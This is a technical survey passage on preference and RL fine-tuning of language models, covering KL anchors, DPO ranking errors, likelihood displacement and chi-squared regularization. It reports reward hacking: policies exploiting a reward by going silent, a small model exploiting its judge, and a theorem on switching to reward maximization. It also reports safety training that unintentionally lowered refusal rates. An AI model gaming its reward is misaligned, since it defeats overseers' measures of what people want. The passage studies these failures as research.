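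Zhai and colleagues limit both the number of searches and the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find the director's name and then use it in a second search. Repeating a single search cannot replace the second. With up to five rounds of interaction and 64 attempts, the trained agent solved five of the 100 two-step questions that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent solved. The trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the AIME pattern, even though training included a KL penalty.

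Zhai and colleagues conclude that the trained agent can solve questions that the base agent could not solve with any sampling budget. Their data do not establish this, because an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The five-to-one split is also weak evidence: if each of the six questions were equally likely to favor either agent, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each agent solved three problems that the other did not. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions is stronger evidence, because the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine two-step questions that the fine-tuned agent did not, while the reverse was true of only one. Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute the improvement to a shift toward strategies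 that the base model already had.

### How much the KL anchor contributes

Shen and colleagues' standard runs had no KL anchor, so the anchor did not cause the lost coverage in their results. They attribute much of the loss to forgetting. For each problem, they measured how far the success rate rose from its starting value to its peak, and how far it then fell by the end of training. On competition mathematics, the Qwen3 8B model gained 28.2 points and then lost 17.5, a net improvement of 10.7. Once a model stops producing correct answers to a problem, it loses the signal that could restore them.

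Shen and colleagues also compared these runs with KL-anchored ones, using β = 0.001 and β = 0.01, and with replay, which stores the correct answers that the model generates and keeps training on them. On mathematics, both anchors held back learning but still allowed more forgetting than replay, and neither reached replay's final pass@1 or pass@64. On coding, where the base model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the stronger anchor preserved most of that coverage but produced much smaller gains.

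So the anchor limits learning, but removing it is not enough to extend what a model can do. A fixed reference can protect abilities the base model had, while replay also protects those acquired during training. With replay and no anchor, Qwen3 8B's pass@1 on mathematics rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Its pass@64 rose from 68.8% to 75.5%, still slightly below the base model's 77.3%.

In theory, an anchor preserves variety among correct answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that without an anchor, a pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to a policy that repeats one correct answer and a policy that gives many. With an anchor, the ideal policy keeps correct answers in the reference's proportions. In his example, three correct answers with reference probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18% approach 20%, 44% and 36% as β approaches zero. The reference thus determines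 the ranking among equally rewarded answers, however small β becomes. A real model may be unable to represent this ideal distribution, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then pushes it toward a handful of correct answers.

### From checkable answers to human preferences

Sampling is probably less of an obstacle in training on human preferences. A reward model gives graded scores, so training can still favor the better answers in a mediocre group, whereas a group of wrong answers to a mathematics problem provides no training signal. Raters would also accept many different texts. The preferred answer in a misranked pair may have a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled, but the policy can learn to be equally helpful or polite without producing that exact wording. Li and Liu suggest, based on their framework rather than measurements, that much training on instructions, format and style only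 stabilizes behavior that the base model already produces readily.

Best-of-N works well on mathematics because a program can recognize the correct answer. When a reward model picks the answer instead, a larger N makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model overrates. The pass@k results are therefore a better guide to whether a model can produce a good answer than to whether preference training will select it. They also do not measure how often training reverses the ranking of a recorded pair, and a policy can become much more reliable without correcting any of these rankings.

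### When the anchor restrains too little

The opposite worry is that a policy can stay close to the reference and still do things that no trustworthy person would. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can happen because the reference only imitates people. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the person. Training discourages an imitator from giving low probability to what people do, but does not force it to rule out everything they would never do.

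Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any program that fits the behavior so far can be extended with an n-bit clause that makes it maximize reward after some event that has never happened before. The extended program has at least 2^(−n) of the original's weight, and past data can't distinguish the two because they have made identical predictions. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward maximization a probability share of at least 2^(−n), so a policy can switch to it while adding at most n·log 2 nats of KL divergence. For a 20-bit clause, that is less than 14 nats in total, however long the policy continues to maximize reward.

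More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider that plausible when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want.

One experiment tested part of the argument by training Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher in a conversation. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the untrained Mixtral served as both the student and the reference. The KL divergence was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation, the distance limits at β = 0.1 for reward gains of 1 and 2. The policies used much of this allowance early to switch to saying nothing, since an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat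 policies and 89% with the 20-nat ones.

A budget of 10 nats should confine a policy to behavior that appears in at least about one in 22,000 of the reference's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers answer students with repeated silence even that often, so the policy was probably further from human behavior than from the imitator. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a simple pattern while diverging little from the reference. It does not confirm the theorem, which assumes an imitator that no one could build, and a policy that stays silent has not seized control of its reward.

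Their proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. As long as the set includes the correct model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The theory guarantees that requests for help become rare over time.

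No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Using the imitator as the reference would also make rare good answers harder to reach, because if a single plausible model gave an answer zero probability, the imitator would too, and no reward could restore it.

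## Whether better rankings give better answers

Correcting a ranking error is worthwhile only if it leads to better answers. Chen and colleagues, who documented the errors, did not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and answer length alone can distort it. In their experiments, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy was still rising, which is a stronger reason to leave some errors alone.

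### Checkpoints during DPO

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using the settings from their reversal experiment. They tested checkpoints from the start of training up to the one with the lowest held-out loss. At each checkpoint, they measured ranking accuracy and had the model answer 500 training prompts. GPT-4, prompted by AlpacaEval's automatic annotator, compared its answers with the reference model's. They also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

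Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model had moved a certain distance from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly while the win rate declined. The held-out loss was still falling during this decline, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have kept a model that was past its best win rate. Most reversals came much later. The experiment did not measure win rates that late, but the trend gives little reason to expect an improvement.

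Chen and colleagues speculate that once the policy is far from the reference, continuing to widen the margins damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The experiment fits this explanation but cannot confirm it, because distance from the reference grew along with training time, and the decline could equally come from repeated updates on one kind of data. With 500 comparisons, each win rate also has a standard error of about two points.

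### Scaling the reference term

The second experiment varied the influence of the reference directly. It multiplied the reference's margin by a constant γ:

−log σ(β(δ(π_θ) − γ·δ(π_ref))).

Setting γ = 1 gives DPO, and γ = 0 gives the plain logistic loss without a reference model. Chen and colleagues trained nine Pythia 2.8B models, with γ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and used the same judge.

The ideal margin under this loss is γ·δ(π_ref) + Δr/β. The table gives this margin for the worked pair, with β = 0.1 and 75% agreement, and compares the pair's initial gradient weight with that of a pair the reference ranks correctly by 20 nats.

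| γ | Ideal margin, worked pair (nats) | Initial weight, worked pair | Initial weight, pair at +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +11 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 (DPO) | −9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −19 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −29 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction among the models with γ of 1.25 or more. As in the first experiment, they rose together in models whose weights had stayed near the reference model's, but not in models whose weights had moved further away.

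The agreement at high γ is based on only four models, trained with more weight on the reference than in ordinary DPO. Changing γ also changes which pairs dominate training, as the last two columns show, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance. Removing the reference does not always lower win rates, either. SimPO, which uses no reference, beat DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, although it harmed calibration more in a later test.

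### Methods that improve both

More recent work has improved rankings and win rates together. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, replaces negative reference margins with zero. They report better results on measures based on the policy's own margins, and an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO improved both the ranking of preference pairs and scores on exam questions.

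The better rankings did not necessarily cause the better answers. On misranked pairs, HyPO's loss is the same as the plain logistic loss without a reference model. HyPO therefore also makes larger updates on those pairs and holds the model less closely to the reference model, and either change could improve the model's answers without reversing any ranking.

Win rates can also rise with little change in rankings, as the results of supervised fine-tuning on good preferred answers suggest.

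To test whether correcting misranked pairs causes HyPO's gain, a developer could train a second model with the same extra gradient weight on randomly chosen pairs, then compare the two models at equal answer length and equal KL divergence from the reference. If the second model won as often, correcting the misranked pairs would not be the reason for the gain. A developer could also compare prompts within a single model. If correcting the order of pairs improves answers, new answers should improve more on prompts whose recorded pairs changed order than on similar prompts whose pairs did not.

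### When the label is wrong

Reversing a ranking helps only if the label is right. Each HH-RLHF label records one person's choice, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Neither dataset has repeated human votes on the same pair, so we can't use them to measure how often a label disagrees with the majority.

Alpaca Farm's validation pairs do have several votes each, and some of its prompts come from HH-RLHF. Chen and colleagues scored models on these pairs with and without ties (pairs on which the raters split evenly). Including ties lowered GPT-2's accuracy by sums from 40.2% to 34.8% and Llama 2 7B's from 42.1% to 36.4%. To produce these drops, ties must make up at least about 13% of the pairs, even if the models got every tie wrong, and on those pairs the raters had no majority preference for a model to learn.

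Contested pairs are also more common among misranked pairs than among pairs in general. Suppose the same share of raters agrees on every pair, the dataset records one rater's vote, and the reference misranks 45% of the recorded pairs, as in Yuan and colleagues' count for a preference-trained model. If the raters' split does not depend on whether the reference sides with the majority, we can calculate from the agreement rate what share of misranked pairs have a minority opinion as their label.

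| Raters who agree with the majority | Misranked pairs with a minority label |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 65% | 52% |

In the middle row, the reference appears to misrank 45% of the recorded pairs, which means its ranking matches the majority's on 60% of all pairs. A quarter of those pairs look misranked because the recorded vote was a dissenting one, and they make up 15% of the dataset. The reference is wrong on the other 40% of pairs, and the recorded vote shows the error in three-quarters of them, or 30% of the dataset. The reference was therefore right on one-third of the pairs it appears to misrank.

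These figures illustrate the problem but do not estimate its size in either dataset. GPT-4's verdicts are not random draws from human opinion and may consistently favor certain styles. Gao and colleagues' label-flipping tests also suggest that bad labels are not the main difficulty, although the reward model they used to find suspect labels may share those labels' biases.

### Likelihood displacement

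A model can get worse even when the preference label is correct and training reverses the ranking error. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. The lost probability must go to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

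Their simplest experiment used prompts that state an opinion and ask the model whether it agrees, and each reply was a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
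|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because only the spelling changed. In the other cases, the paired tokens had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

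The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Consider a toy version in which every vector is a single number: +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. To raise No's score relative to Never's, training must increase the hidden number. But each unit of increase adds 1 to the score of Yes while subtracting 1 from No and 2 from Never. An increase of one unit has this effect:

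| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 30% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 45% | 7% |
| Yes | 25% | 80% |

"No" is now more likely than "Never", so ranking accuracy on this pair has risen from 0% to 100%. But the model used to give one of these two negative replies 75% of the time, and now it answers "Yes" 80% of the time.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for gradient training with very small steps. With one-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. For longer answers, hidden embeddings matter too. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected answers. Their similarity measure, the CHES score, is

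⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where the first term is an inner product and the second a squared length. When they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores showed more displacement. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred answers became more likely.

In a test of safety training, DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had the models generate a pair of answers to each prompt, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the models on these pairs. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely to favor another, and probability moved to answers that complied.

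These pairs were on-policy, which shows a risk in the remedy of training a model on its own answers. Two samples from one model can be too similar for training to have the intended effect. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

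Displacement differs from the failure that Chen and colleagues describe. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answer often remained more likely than the rejected one even as both became less likely. The two problems may also tend to affect different pairs. Pairs with high CHES scores tend to have longer rejected answers, and a reference usually ranks those pairs correctly because length lowers the rejected answer's probability. Based on length alone, displacement should be worst on pairs that need no correction.

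Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is usually benign there, and they do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal. Ranking accuracy cannot distinguish benign displacement from catastrophic displacement, because it covers only the recorded answers and the harm occurs in other answers.

### What the anchor protects

The KL anchor limits how much probability can move to answers outside the data. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) tested its effect on skills that the training data did not cover. Lin and Han collected wrong answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3 8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct each one with as few edits as possible, which gave about 4,000 pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers steadily reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, but DPO on the same pairs did not.

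DPO also uses the wrong answers, so Lin and Han added a control that trained only on the corrected ones but measured progress against the reference:

−log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))).

This approach preserved instruction-following as well as DPO did. The paper attributes the result to the weight on each answer's gradient, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the answer's probability rises above its probability under the reference model. At an implied reward of 10, the weight is about 0.00005.

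In Lin and Han's experiment, a fading weight stopped training before the model lost other skills, although a similar fading weight causes premature satisfaction on misranked pairs. DPO still did not reliably reinforce good answers. Late in training, the implied reward of the corrected answers stopped growing, while that of the wrong answers fell sharply.

In RLHF, the anchor also guards against over-optimization, in which a policy's measured reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. Ackermann and colleagues describe a case where a small Qwen model was trained on grade-school math using scores from a slightly larger model that could see the correct answers. The small model found ways to exploit this judge, and its true reward collapsed.

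### A stronger anchor

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization. Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the policy comes to give it every time. The KL divergence is only 6.9 nats, but the policy now depends entirely on an answer that few comparisons are likely to have covered. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself and not with its logarithm. Write z for π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Where DPO uses log z for each answer, χPO uses z + log z, so its loss on a pair is

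−log σ(β[(z_w + log z_w) − (z_l + log z_l)]).

The method also clips the difference in brackets, after multiplying by β, to a range set by the largest possible reward.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL anchor allows the ideal policy to make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference. χPO's limit is roughly 11 times, which makes misranked pairs much harder to correct. If the worked pair's answers were the only two possible, χPO's ideal policy would make the preferred one about 10 times as likely as before, moving the margin from −20 to −17.7. DPO's would move it to −9. χPO would need a β of about 5 billionths to bring the pair to a tie.

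Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible answers. A is common and fairly good, D is common and bad, and B and C are rare, but one of them is excellent. A small dataset may compare only A and D, which gives the learner no evidence about whether B or C is better. The table shows the resulting policies at β = 0.1 if the learner guesses wrong.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
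|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO ranks the recorded pair correctly, with A far more likely than D. But it also makes both answers less likely than they were under the reference, and it nearly always gives the worthless answer C. In this case the same shift in probability is both likelihood displacement and over-optimization. A larger β helps, but even at its best setting DPO's average reward is only about 0.34. The example is deliberately harsh, since the learner can choose between only two reward functions and picks the wrong one.

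Let C(π) be the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the answers that a policy π generates. In theory, with n training pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average reward is below that of any other policy π by at most order √(C(π)/n), ignoring factors that depend on the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. DPO's guarantee depends instead on whichever policy π_ref covers worst among those that training could produce.

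The χ² penalty works because it grows faster than the learned reward's error as the policy moves away from the reference. Let ε be the reward's typical error on the reference's answers, and D the policy's χ² divergence from the reference. The error on the policy's own answers is then at most about ε√(1 + D), which is close to ε√D for large D. The penalty subtracts βD, and ε√D − βD is never more than ε²/(4β), so the policy cannot gain much from the reward's mistakes however far it moves.

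Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the average win rates over three seeds:

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting, shown in the first row, the methods performed about equally. χPO did better when training went on longer or β was low, the two main ways of making DPO reverse more rankings. At β = 0.005, DPO's output became almost worthless. χPO avoided this collapse, but its model was not clearly better than one from a well-tuned DPO run, and χPO also got worse after four passes at the higher β.

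The argument for a stronger anchor has a gap that matters for misranked pairs. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference generates both answers in every pair, so an answer that is rare under the reference is also rare in the data, and its learned reward is uncertain. But UltraFeedback's answers come from a range of other models, so its raters may have directly compared an answer that the reference would almost never write. In that case, a low reference probability does not mean that there is little evidence about the answer. χPO still restrains the policy from raising that answer's probability, even if the label is reliable. The remaining danger is that raising it also raises the probability of other answers that no one compared.
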